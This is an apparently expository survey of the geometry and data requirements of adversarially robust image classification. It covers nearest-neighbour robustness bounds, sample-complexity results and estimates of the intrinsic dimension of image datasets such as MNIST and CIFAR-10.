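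The classifier predicts class 1 within 0.1 of P and class 2 elsewhere. If an attacker can move inputs by 0.01, the class 1 inputs at risk are those between 0.09 and 0.1 from P, which make up 10% of the class. In 100 dimensions, almost none of class 2 is at risk, because the region around P covers less than 10^(−100) of the sphere. Overall robust accuracy is therefore about 95%, even though the classes touch and so are not r-separated for any r above zero. However, an attacker who can move inputs by 0.1 can move all of class 1 across the boundary.

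Pal and colleagues also consider a version in which class 2 is concentrated around the point opposite P and lies entirely in that half of the sphere. The classes are then about 1.47 apart, and the nearest-class classifier is robust to any perturbation of up to about 0.73.

### Two meanings of concentration

The word "concentration" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. "Concentration of measure" describes a distribution in which almost all the probability lies near any fairly large set, as on the high-dimensional sphere. This makes robustness harder, because an error region of any reasonable size is close to most inputs. Data "concentrated on a small set" have most of their probability in a tiny volume, and Pal and colleagues prove that this is necessary for robustness. *It Is All About Data* reports that highly concentrated datasets are inevitably non-robust, while Shafahi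 and colleagues write that highly concentrated datasets can be relatively safe. These claims do not contradict each other, because they use the word in different senses.

The same data can be concentrated in both senses. Gilmer and colleagues' inner sphere has zero volume in the 500-dimensional space, which allows a gap between the classes. But the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, so if a classifier misclassifies even a small part of it, most inputs are close to an error.

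### From existence to a working classifier

Yang and colleagues showed that ordinary network designs can represent robust classifiers. They gave their training procedure access to the test images, and on CIFAR-10 the resulting network was 100% accurate on clean test images and 99.99% accurate under attack. This shows that the network is large enough to be robust on those images, but it doesn't show whether the network would be robust on new ones. When they used standard adversarial training without the test images, accuracy under attack was about 93% on the training images and only 43.5% on the test images.

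The concentric spheres show that training can fail to find a robust classifier even when the network can represent one. Gilmer and colleagues used a network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, with its shape set by 500 coefficients. The network classifies every point on both spheres correctly if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all of them were in this range. After training on one million points, more than half were outside it, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points, because coefficients that were too high offset those that were too low for typical inputs. They also started one network with all its coefficients in the right range and trained it further. Its average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples.

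A neighbourhood graph, like those in label propagation, does much better on this problem. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2 (about 1.41). In high dimensions, two points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. The inner points therefore all link to one another, while the outer points have no links. A small perturbation of a new point does not change this pattern, so the classifier is robust. But this method relies on a threshold that suits these two spheres.

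Pal and colleagues' theorems also give no general procedure for finding the robust classifier, so they are compatible with proofs that finding one can take too much computation. With a finite training set, the obvious substitute for the nearest-class rule is to copy the label of the nearest training example. The two rules are guaranteed to agree only when the examples densely cover the supports of the classes.

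## How much data does a neighbour-based classifier need to be robust?

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest example, uses the simplest case of label propagation's formula for new points. That example can be one that came with a label or one that propagation labelled correctly. How many examples, of either kind, does the classifier need to withstand every change within the budget?

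### A safe distance for each prediction

Let a be the distance from an input x to the nearest training example of its own class, and b the distance to the nearest example of any other class. An attacker moves x by δ. By the triangle inequality, the own-class example is now at most a + ‖δ‖ away, and every other-class example is still at least b − ‖δ‖ away. The prediction therefore stays correct as long as a + ‖δ‖ < b − ‖δ‖, which means

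‖δ‖ < (b − a)/2

Suppose an input's nearest training point is at distance a, and the nearest training point with a different label from that one is at distance b. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier then gives the same answer after any change to the input smaller than (b − a)/2. If a = 3 and b = 5, for example, no change smaller than 1 can alter the answer. This bound holds in any norm, and anyone with the training set can compute it without running an attack.

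In the L2 norm the true safe distance is often larger. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, use the flat boundary halfway between two training examples. If the examples are c apart, and x is a distance a from the own-class example and b from the other-class example, then x is (b² − a²)/(2c) from that boundary. Since c is at most a + b, this is never less than (b − a)/2. With a = 3, b = 5 and c = 4, it is 2 instead of 1. They also compute the exact smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. For each other-class example, the inputs closer to it than to any own-class example form a region with flat faces. Finding the distance from x to that region is a standard optimisation problem, solvable in polynomial time, and the smallest of these distances is the size of the smallest perturbation. The same calculation is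 NP-hard for ordinary neural networks. Some earlier attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers searched only along straight lines towards training examples of another class, which can overestimate the smallest perturbation by an arbitrarily large factor.

Suppose the classes are r-separated and every possible input is within h of a training example of its own class. Then a is at most h and b is at least 2r, so by the half-difference rule the classifier withstands every perturbation smaller than r − h/2. More data can reduce h, and as h approaches 0 this bound approaches r, the guarantee for the nearest-class classifier.

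### Weighted votes

The new-point formula in label propagation usually averages over many neighbours, with Gaussian weights wⱼ and values yⱼ between 0 and 1:

f(x) = Σ wⱼ yⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The gradient of each weight is wⱼ(xⱼ − x)/σ². Writing pⱼ for each neighbour's share of the total weight, the quotient rule gives

∇f(x) = (1/σ²) × [Σ pⱼ xⱼ yⱼ − (Σ pⱼ xⱼ)(Σ pⱼ yⱼ)]

The bracket is the weighted covariance between the neighbours' positions and their labels. If all the neighbours that contribute have the same label, the covariance is zero and a tiny change to the input has no effect. The covariance is also zero in any direction in which the neighbours' positions do not vary, which is why a step straight off a perfectly flat manifold leaves the vote unchanged. In general, the slope in any direction is at most

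√(f(1 − f)) × s/σ²

where s is the weighted standard deviation of the neighbours' positions in that direction. In the five-point chain with a gap, the slope is 0.08 at position 0.5, among points of one class, and 0.74 at position 2.5, inside the gap.

A slope only describes very small steps, so larger ones need a separate bound. Moving the input by δ multiplies the weight of each example xⱼ by exp(xⱼ·δ/σ²) and by a factor common to all examples, which cancels in the ratio between the votes for the two classes. If no two voting examples are more than R apart, that ratio changes by a factor of at most exp(R‖δ‖/σ²). With R = 2, σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99 to 1, for example, the prediction is safe against changes up to about 0.57. As σ shrinks towards zero, the nearest example of each class dominates that class's vote, and the safe distance becomes (b² − a²)/(2R), which is the halfway-boundary formula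 with R in place of c.

### Covering the tube around a manifold

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) ask how densely the training examples must cover a manifold. In their model, each class has its own k-dimensional manifold inside a d-dimensional space, and an attacker may start from any point on it. A robust classifier must then be correct at every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a tube that has all d dimensions, even when the manifold has only one or two.

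They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier is correct on the whole tube if every point of the manifold is within a distance h of a training example and h is at most 2(r − ε), where r is half the gap between the classes. This is the earlier guarantee of r − h/2, solved for h. They compare this classifier with an idealised version of adversarial training, a learner that is certain to be correct only within r of each training example. A point in the tube can be ε + h from the nearest example, so this learner needs h to be at most r − ε, which is half the spacing that the nearest-neighbour classifier allows.

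Halving the spacing matters a great deal in high dimensions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell work this out for two parallel k-dimensional planes a distance of 2 apart, so that r = 1. A point at height ε above one plane is at most √(ε² + h²) from the nearest example on that plane and at least 2 − ε from any example on the other. The nearest-neighbour classifier therefore needs

h ≤ 2√(1 − ε)

while the ball-based learner needs √(ε² + h²) ≤ 1, or

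h ≤ √(1 − ε²)

The number of examples needed to cover a plane is proportional to 1/hᵏ, so the ball-based learner needs (2/√(1 + ε))ᵏ times as many examples. This ratio is at least 2^(k/2), and it is about 18,000 when k = 20 and ε = 0.5.

This is because balls around the examples fill only a small part of the tube. When the examples on a two-dimensional plane are just dense enough for balls of radius 1 to cover the plane, the balls fill at most about a quarter of the radius-1 tube in codimension 10, and under 1% in codimension 500. The comparison is unfavourable to adversarial training, however, because the idealised learner may predict anything outside its balls. A real network's predictions there depend on what it learned inside the balls, and may well be correct.

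### Circles, planes and digits

To test this, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built two artificial datasets with a gap of 2 between the classes and varied the codimension. CIRCLES has two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 random training points on each. PLANES has two parallel squares with sides of length 20. Its 450 training points form a grid, and its test points are at the centres of the grid cells, as far as possible from the training points. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 units. The attacks followed the gradient of the network's loss in one or several steps.

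Ordinary networks trained on CIRCLES became steadily less robust as the codimension rose. Adversarial training on PLANES with a perturbation budget of 1 did not prevent this, and attacks still succeeded with changes smaller than that budget. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points made the network more robust, but still less so than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points, which made no errors under attack.

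Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of the perturbations on CIRCLES. With a codimension of 1, 88% of them were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with about 11% of random directions. With a codimension of 500, 93% were, but almost all random directions are that close to perpendicular in that case, so we can infer little about the network from this result.

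The attackers in these comparisons built their adversarial examples against networks and then tested the nearest-neighbour classifier on the same examples. Surviving an attack designed for a different model is weak evidence of robustness. On the artificial datasets, robustness can instead be worked out from the geometry. The two grids in PLANES have the same bounds and spacing, so each training point has a counterpart directly opposite, and the classifier's boundary is exactly the plane halfway between. No change smaller than 1 can cross it. On CIRCLES, 1,000 random points typically put every part of both circles within about 0.07 of a training point, so the half-difference rule guarantees robustness up to about 0.96.

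MNIST has no such guarantee, so the choice of attack matters more. On examples built against an adversarially trained network in the L-infinity norm, the nearest-neighbour classifier was about as accurate as that network up to ε = 0.3, the perturbation size used in training. At ε = 0.5 it still classified 78% of the examples correctly, while the network classified none correctly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then wrote an attack for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which repeatedly moves an image away from neighbours of its true class and towards neighbours of other classes. This attack succeeded, but the adversarially trained network resisted the same images. However, some of the altered digits had begun to look like the wrong class. The network classified one of them as a 0 with 91% confidence, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell think most people would call it an 8. With perturbations this large,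 some of the classifier's apparent errors may be correct answers for images whose true class has changed.

Wang, Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of choosing an attack by computing the robust error of nearest-neighbour classifiers exactly. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this error was lower than that of a convolutional network. So on simple images, nearest-neighbour classifiers are more robust than at least some networks.

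In a follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) tried to give networks the same advantage. During training, they let the attacker move each image to any point closer to the original than to any training image of another class, rather than only within a ball around it. On MNIST, accuracy at ε = 0.4 was 76.3%, against 2.6% for a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, both methods averaged 29% accuracy over a range of values of ε. The new regions help only if the nearest training image is a good guide to the true class, which is much less often the case for photographs than for digits.

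### How many neighbours should vote?

So far each input has had one certain label. When labels are uncertain, copying the nearest example's label is risky. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, study a classifier that takes a majority vote among the k nearest examples. They prove that if k stays fixed and both labels are possible around an input, the distance from that input to the nearest point the classifier labels differently shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

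Suppose 90% of the examples in some region have label 1, and k = 3. The chance that three neighbours all have label 0 is one in a thousand. But as data accumulate, even a tiny ball around the input contains many separate groups of three. With 10,000 such groups, at least one is almost certain to be all 0s, and the attacker only has to move the input there. Clean accuracy hardly suffers (with k = 1 it approaches 82% in this region, where the best possible is 90%), but robust accuracy falls to zero. If every example near the input has the same label, more data do not create this problem and a fixed k is enough.

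A vote among more neighbours averages out the exceptions. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that the classifier becomes as robust as the best possible classifier of ordinary accuracy if k is of the order of

√(d × n × log n)

For MNIST, with d = 784 and n = 60,000, this k comes to about 23,000 if the unknown constant is 1. Each digit has only about 6,000 training images, so most of the neighbours that vote would belong to the wrong class. The researchers call such a k too high for practical use and leave open whether it must be this large. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) confirms that robustness needs more neighbours than accuracy does. Accuracy only requires that k grow without limit while k/n goes to zero, but the paper gives an example in which a k that meets both conditions is too small for robustness.

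The alternative is to clean the training set and keep k = 1. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri keep every example whose label matches a confident local vote at that example and at all examples within a chosen distance. They then delete as few of the others as possible so that no two examples with different labels are within that distance. On a noisy version of the two moons and on measurements of abalone shells, the classifier trained on cleaned data was more robust than the plain one. On MNIST 1s and 7s, with 2,000 training images in 784 dimensions, it was slightly less accurate under small attacks and more accurate under large ones. Their strongest attack moved inputs along a straight line towards another class, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower than those measured.

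A classifier that relies on nearby data is not necessarily robust. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) finds that histogram classifiers, unlike nearest-neighbour ones, do not become robust on well-separated classes as data accumulate. A histogram classifier divides the space into boxes and assigns each box the most common label among its training points, so a small perturbation can move an input into a box with no training points to determine its label. A nearest-neighbour classifier can always use the closest training point, however far it is from the input.

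### Easy to classify, hard to classify robustly

Prach and Lampert construct a family of problems where a learner needs almost no data to be accurate but an enormous amount to be robust. Each input has d coordinates, and the first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, so together they specify one corner of a cube. An arbitrary rule assigns each corner a label, also +1 or −1. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number, such as 0.01.

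A classifier that uses the sign of the last coordinate is always right on unperturbed inputs. But an attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a change of only 0.01, leaving only the corner to indicate the label. A robust classifier can instead round the first d − 1 coordinates to the nearest corner and look up its label, which works for every perturbation smaller than 1. Learning this classifier requires a labelled example at nearly every corner, because the label of one corner gives no information about the others.

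For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses only 23 coordinates, which give about 4.2 million corners. The training set reaches at most 1.2% of them. The learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6% on average. The cluster assumption holds perfectly, since each corner is a tight cluster with a single label and neighbouring corners are 2 apart. Unlabelled data would reveal all 4.2 million clusters, but the learner would still need a label for each one.

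Prach and Lampert also prove that an exponential amount of data is always enough. Suppose all inputs lie in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and some classifier is robust to L-infinity perturbations of size m. Examples of different classes are then at least 2m apart. If a test point has a training example within m, the half-difference rule guarantees that the nearest-neighbour prediction withstands changes smaller than m/2. To see how often this happens, divide the cube into boxes with sides of at most m. The expected share of test points that fall in a box without a training example is at most the number of boxes divided by e × n, where e ≈ 2.72. With

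n ≥ 37 × ⌈1/m⌉ᵈ

that share is below 1%, and robust accuracy is at least 99%. For CIFAR-10, half the measured gap between classes is about 0.106, so the formula asks for 37 × 10^3072 images.

Robustness does not always need so much more data than accuracy. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, consider inputs that fill a d-dimensional cube fairly evenly, with label probabilities that vary smoothly. In a simple case of their theorem, where those probabilities change at a limited rate and few inputs are close to a tie, the best achievable worst-case excess error is of the order of

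n^(−2/(2+d)) + ε

The first term is the same as without an attacker. The second comes from inputs near the true boundary, and no amount of data removes it. The inputs in this setting vary widely in every direction, so no tiny coordinate lets the classifier become accurate with little data. In 20 dimensions, cutting the first term to a tenth takes 100 billion times as much data.

### Why low dimension is not enough

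The impossible figure for CIFAR-10 comes from covering the whole cube, but under the manifold assumption images occupy only a small part of it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's covering condition depends on the manifold's dimension k rather than the number of pixels, but the number of examples it requires still grows exponentially with k.

Take a flat k-dimensional patch with sides ten times the covering radius h. If the budget is half of r, the nearest-neighbour condition allows h = r, so such a patch is only five times as wide as the gap between the classes. In a square grid with spacing g, the point farthest from the examples is at the centre of a cell, √k × g/2 away. Setting this equal to h gives g = 2h/√k, and the grid needs

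(10h/g)ᵏ = (5√k)ᵏ

examples. A grid is not the most economical arrangement, but no arrangement can use fewer examples than the volume of the patch divided by the volume of a ball of radius h.

| Dimension k | Examples in a grid | Fewest possible, by volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 32 |
| 5 | 170,000 | 19,000 |
| 10 | 10^12 | 4 × 10^9 |
| 20 | 10^27 | 4 × 10^21 |

Even with twenty dimensions, which would be very few for photographs, the grid for this one small patch needs about 10^27 examples. Most of them can be unlabelled images if propagation labels them correctly, but nobody has that many unlabelled images.

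Prach and Lampert reach a similar figure from CIFAR-10 data. The distance from a test image to its nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows, roughly as it would on a 28-dimensional manifold, so doubling the number of training images brings the nearest one only about 2.4% closer. They estimate that it would take at least 10^31 images to bring the nearest one to an L2 distance of about 1.

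### What more data does for networks

Networks do far better than we would expect from these numbers. Prach and Lampert trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured the accuracy guaranteed under any L2 change of up to 36/255, about 0.14. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points, up to 62% with the full set. Longer training on the same images helped much less. Adding generated images continued the trend for a while, and the best network of this type, which other researchers trained with a million generated images, reached 78.1%. If these networks had to cover the manifold as a nearest-neighbour classifier does, a few doublings would have made almost no difference, so they must be using regularities that hold across much larger distances.

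The shortage of data makes networks fail to generalise. Prach and Lampert's networks could fit the training images almost perfectly, even with guaranteed robustness to changes of size 1, but did much worse on test images.

Prach and Lampert also looked in real images for a counterpart to the tiny coordinate in their construction. Principal component analysis rewrites each image in terms of 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of these directions and trained an ordinary network and a Lipschitz network on what remained. The table gives the results as percentages.

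| Directions kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean test accuracy | Lipschitz network, guaranteed robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 62 |

The directions after the first 512 contain 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network can correctly classify 85% of test images from them alone. A robust classifier can barely use them, because an attacker can erase such small differences within the perturbation budget. With the middle directions removed, CIFAR-10 behaves much like the cube, with 86% clean accuracy and 35% robust accuracy.

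The full dataset is less extreme. A network can reach 91% clean accuracy using only the first 512 directions, so it does not need the faint ones to classify well. Those 512 directions also support nearly all of the robust accuracy that Prach and Lampert achieved. The experiment therefore shows that CIFAR-10 contains a fragile shortcut, but not that accuracy depends on it.

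## Do natural images satisfy the assumptions?

Label propagation and nearest-neighbour classifiers rely on the distance between whole images, so they work only if nearby images usually show the same thing. When distance is measured in raw pixels, this is true of handwritten digits but mostly untrue of photographs. A network can still classify most CIFAR-10 photographs from faint pixel differences alone.

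### Neighbours in pixel space

Abouelnaga, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *CIFAR-10*, classified photographs by a vote among the nearest training images. On raw pixels, accuracy was 33.86%, compared with 10% for guessing. On MNIST, copying the label of the nearest image has an error rate of only 3.09%, which *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) confirms.

The photographs contain the necessary information, since convolutional networks in the same study reached about 93%. Even logistic regression, a linear method, got 37.5%. The neighbour vote's accuracy rose to 41.78% when Abouelnaga and colleagues kept only the 30 principal components with the most variance, and fell back to 34.93% with ten. The faint components are informative, as Prach and Lampert's networks showed, but they increase the distance between images of the same class as well as between images of different classes,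 and a neighbour vote counts these differences whether or not they are relevant to the class.

Errors of this kind do more harm to label propagation, because it works along chains. Suppose each link in the graph joins two images of the same class with probability q, and otherwise leads to one of the other nine classes at random. After t links, the chance of being in the starting class is

1/10 + 9/10 × ((q − 1/10) / (9/10))ᵗ

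With q = 0.97, roughly the MNIST figure, this is 91% after three links. With q = 0.34 it is 12%, barely better than guessing. (Real errors are not random. On MNIST they probably involve the same few odd digits again and again, so real chains there should last longer.)

This is presumably why tests of graph methods on CIFAR-10 tend to avoid raw pixels. *Interface Laplace Learning* (2024) builds its graph from the features of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, because these features give a better graph. With learned features and 4,000 labels per class, Robertson and colleagues measured 80.9% accuracy for label propagation on CIFAR-10.

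Clustering without labels is a more direct test of the cluster assumption. *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation* (2018) lists results for two classical methods. K-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres, was 57.2% accurate on MNIST and 22.9% on CIFAR-10. Spectral clustering, which uses the smoothest eigenvectors of a graph Laplacian, was 69.6% accurate on MNIST and 24.7% on CIFAR-10. So even the digits do not form ten clear clusters. This is compatible with the cluster assumption, which lets a class span several clusters, but ten labels may not be enough to cover every cluster.

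### Separated but not clustered

The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes are consistent with these results, because clusters also require images of the same class to be close to each other, or at least linked by short steps.

Pixel distance puts images of the same class far apart because it compares values at fixed positions. For example, a handwritten 1 might be a white stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 wide on a black background. Shifting it one pixel to the right turns one column of 20 pixels black and another white, so the L2 distance is √40, or about 6.3. Adding a bar 8 pixels long and 2 thick at the top turns the 1 into a 7 but changes only 16 pixels, so the distance is 4. A nearest-neighbour classifier whose training set held just the shifted 1 and the 7 would classify the original as a 7. The L-infinity norm can't distinguish the two changes, because both distances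 are 1.

Shifting a photograph slightly can also move it farther in pixel space than replacing its subject. Suppose the colour values of neighbouring pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird over a field typically differ by 0.1. The picture has 3,072 colour values, so a one-pixel shift moves it a Euclidean distance of about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5. If the bird occupies 8 × 8 pixels, replacing it with an airplane whose colour values differ from the bird's by 0.3 moves the picture only 0.3 × √192 ≈ 4.2.

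A better distance measure can greatly reduce errors on digits. *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* reports that allowing a one-pixel shift in any of eight directions reduces the MNIST error rate from 3.09% to 2.3%. A measure that lets pixels shift independently and compares local gradients reduces it to 0.52%. As in Zhou and colleagues' shift-tolerant graph, the gain comes from using knowledge about digits rather than more images.

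These distances are all much larger than the usual perturbation budgets. A shift of 5.5 is eleven times the L2 budget of 0.5, and Prach and Lampert's figures imply that the nearest training image to a CIFAR-10 test image is typically about 9 away. So labels can be smooth within the budget even though they are not smooth between neighbouring photographs.

### Distance concentration and hubs

High-dimensional data can also have a more general problem called distance concentration, in which all distances become nearly equal. Between two random points in the cube of possible images, the squared difference in each coordinate averages 1/6. In 3,072 dimensions the typical distance is therefore √(3,072/6) ≈ 22.6, with a standard deviation of only about 0.24. Among 50,000 random points, the nearest to a given point is only about 4% closer than the average one.

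Hubness is a related effect, in which a few points are the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Suppose 50,000 points come from a bell-shaped distribution that varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A point slightly closer to the centre than usual is also slightly closer to every other point, and because all the distances are nearly equal, this small difference decides which point is nearest. By a rough calculation, a point three standard deviations closer to the centre than average is the nearest neighbour of about 90 others, while a typical point is the nearest neighbour of none. If a hub has the wrong class for most of the points around it, a neighbour-based classifier misclassifies all of those points.

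Photographs vary far more in some directions than in others, which relieves distance concentration. If λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction, the participation ratio

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

counts the directions that contribute substantially. For bell-shaped data, the standard deviation of squared distances, relative to their mean, is √(2 / participation ratio). Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured a participation ratio of about 10 for the images of a single CIFAR-10 class. Distances within a class should then vary by roughly 22%, compared with about 1% if all 3,072 directions contributed equally. So concentration over the whole data set is probably not the main reason why neighbours mislead on CIFAR-10.

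Among the closest neighbours, the intrinsic dimension d matters more. The number of points within a distance t of an image grows like tᵈ, so the tenth neighbour is about 10^(1/d) times as far away as the first. That factor is 3.2 for d = 2, 1.19 for d = 13 and 1.09 for d = 26. At d = 26, a small shift or a change of lighting can easily change a distance by 9%, which is enough to swap the first neighbour with the tenth.

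Hubs probably remain a problem in photographs because contrast varies. Suppose the pixel values in two sharp frog pictures typically differ from mid-grey by 0.25, and those in a foggy ship picture by 0.05. If their patterns are unrelated, the distance per pixel value is √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35 between the frogs and √(0.25² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.25 between a frog and the ship. The frogs are closer to each other than to the ship only if the correlation between the frogs' patterns exceeds about 0.48.

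### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the dimension of several image collections from the same growth law. Their method, which Levina and Bickel introduced, has four steps:

1. For an image x, find the distances T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ to its k nearest neighbours.
2. Compute ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) for each of the first k − 1 neighbours. If points fill d dimensions evenly near x, each (Tⱼ/Tₖ)ᵈ behaves like a random number between 0 and 1, so these logarithms average 1/d.
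3. Average them to get an estimate of 1/d at x.
4. Average the estimates over all images, and invert the result.

Neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension. For example, if the five nearest images are at distances 8.0, 8.6, 9.0, 9.3 and 9.5, the logarithms of the largest distance divided by each of the others are 0.172, 0.100, 0.054 and 0.021. Their average is 0.087, and its reciprocal gives an estimate of 11.5 dimensions. Distances of 4.0, 6.0, 7.5, 8.5 and 9.5 would give 2.4.

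| Collection | Values per image | Estimate with k = 3 | Estimate with k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

Pope and colleagues tested the method on pictures of dogs from an image generator whose input is a list of 128 numbers. They varied some of these numbers and fixed any others at zero, so the number of free inputs was an upper limit on the true dimension. With 10,000 pictures and k = 20, they measured about 12 dimensions for 8 free inputs, 28 for 32, and 31 to 32 for both 64 and 128. The estimates for 64 and 128 may be low partly because some inputs had little effect on the picture. But when they added random noise with 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10, their highest estimate was only 197. The number of images the method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so the figures in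 the table are better read as lower limits.

Estimates from other methods vary widely. Pope and colleagues tried three on CIFAR-10 and got 7, 11 and 96. They set these estimates aside because the same methods did badly on the generated dogs. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to MNIST images of the digit 1 and got estimates from 7.9 to 84.7. The same eight methods gave 3.5 to 25.7 on pictures of a sculpted face that vary in only three ways, two for the camera position and one for the lighting.

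Newer estimates come from diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise. For each noisy image, the model learns the direction in which the density of images rises most steeply. Very close to a manifold, these directions point straight back to it, so the number of independent directions gives the codimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and notes that the nearest-neighbour method severely underestimates the dimension. A related estimator, FLIPD, uses how fast the model's log density changes as noise increases. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) describes FLIPD as the most accurate estimator available, but points out that the original proof of its correctness covered only flat manifolds.

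Estimates of the dimension for a single digit range from under 10 to over 150. All are well below 784, which supports the geometric form of the manifold assumption for MNIST. No realistic training set could cover a 152-dimensional manifold, yet nearest-neighbour classification is correct 97% of the time. The digit classes must therefore be regular over much larger distances than the covering argument assumes.

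The dimension affects how many examples networks need to learn. Pope and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two breeds of dog in generated pictures. The networks needed more examples as the number of free inputs to the image generator rose from 16 to 128, while enlarging the pictures made almost no difference. Networks also mostly needed more examples for real image collections with higher dimension, though there were exceptions when there were few training images.

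### One manifold or several

Each of these estimates assumes that there is a manifold. *Testing the manifold hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2016) gives an algorithm that tests this assumption. Some manifold always fits a finite sample, because a single curve that winds enough can pass through every image. The algorithm therefore checks whether the data lie close, on average, to a manifold with limited dimension and volume and a minimum reach. The reach is the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the manifold, so a large reach rules out sharp bends and keeps separate pieces apart. The number of examples needed does not depend on the number of pixels but grows exponentially with the manifold's dimension, which is a serious obstacle for photographs. Pope and colleagues mention the test but estimate dimensions instead.

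A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, and it's hard to see why an image of a 1 should have as many ways to vary as an image of an 8. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) propose in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that images lie on several disconnected manifolds with different dimensions. They first tested whether the images are disconnected. Fawzi and colleagues assumed an image generator that is a continuous function of random noise, and such a generator can produce only a connected set of images. If the real images are disconnected, several generators should do better than one.

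Brown and colleagues trained one generator on each whole collection and a separate generator on each class, using the same total computation. As a control, they trained separate generators on random groups. The table gives a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, so lower values are better.

| Collection | One generator | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
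| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| SVHN | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

Dividing by class helped on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On SVHN, dividing at random did at least as well, although dividing by class worked better there too with a second type of generator. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images in each of its 100 classes, which Brown and colleagues think is too few to train a generator.

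Brown and colleagues call a disconnected set the simplest explanation. But a class is also more uniform than a random group of images, so a small network may model it better even if it touches other classes. Dividing the images into ten clusters found without labels worked about as well as dividing them by class, with scores of 11.4 on MNIST and 139.2 on CIFAR-10. The experiment is therefore good evidence that images come in several groups, but weaker evidence that empty space separates the classes. Brown and colleagues accept that some classes may overlap and suggest that 1s and 7s could belong to the same piece of the set.

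The evidence that classes differ in dimension is stronger. In every dataset except SVHN, the estimated dimension varied more between classes than between random samples of one class. In CIFAR-100, classes with higher dimensions tended to be harder for networks to classify, but the correlations of about −0.25 account for only 6% to 8% of the variance in accuracy.

### Photographs without a clear manifold

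Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, question the manifold picture more deeply. They trained a network to estimate the probability density of 64 × 64 greyscale ImageNet images. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave nearly identical densities, so chance differences between training sets are not a large source of error, though both networks could share a bias.

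The probability densities of test images differ by a factor of up to about 10^14,000. Images of small objects on blank backgrounds have the highest densities, and images full of fine texture have the lowest. Textured images still appear among the test images because there are so many more possible ones.

Guth and colleagues then measured the dimension around each image. They add noise of variance t to every pixel of an image x and let the best possible denoiser remove what it can. If images near x form a flat surface, the denoiser can remove the noise that leads off the surface but not the noise along it. The effective dimension is therefore

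d_eff(x, t) = (average squared error that remains) / t

With t = 0.0001, for instance, the squared noise over 4,096 pixels adds up to about 0.41. If 0.05 remains after denoising, the effective dimension is 500.

For t between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻², the measured dimension around an image took nearly every value from very low to the full 4,096, depending on the image. It was low around pictures with blank backgrounds even at small scales, and nearly full around textured pictures even at large ones. Rounding of pixel values makes the results unreliable below about t = 10⁻⁵, but the usual CIFAR-10 budget, noise with an L2 length of 0.5, is above that threshold, at about t = 6 × 10⁻⁵ here. So at the scale that matters for robustness, there may be thousands of directions off the manifold around a picture of a cup on a white table, and very few around a picture of gravel.

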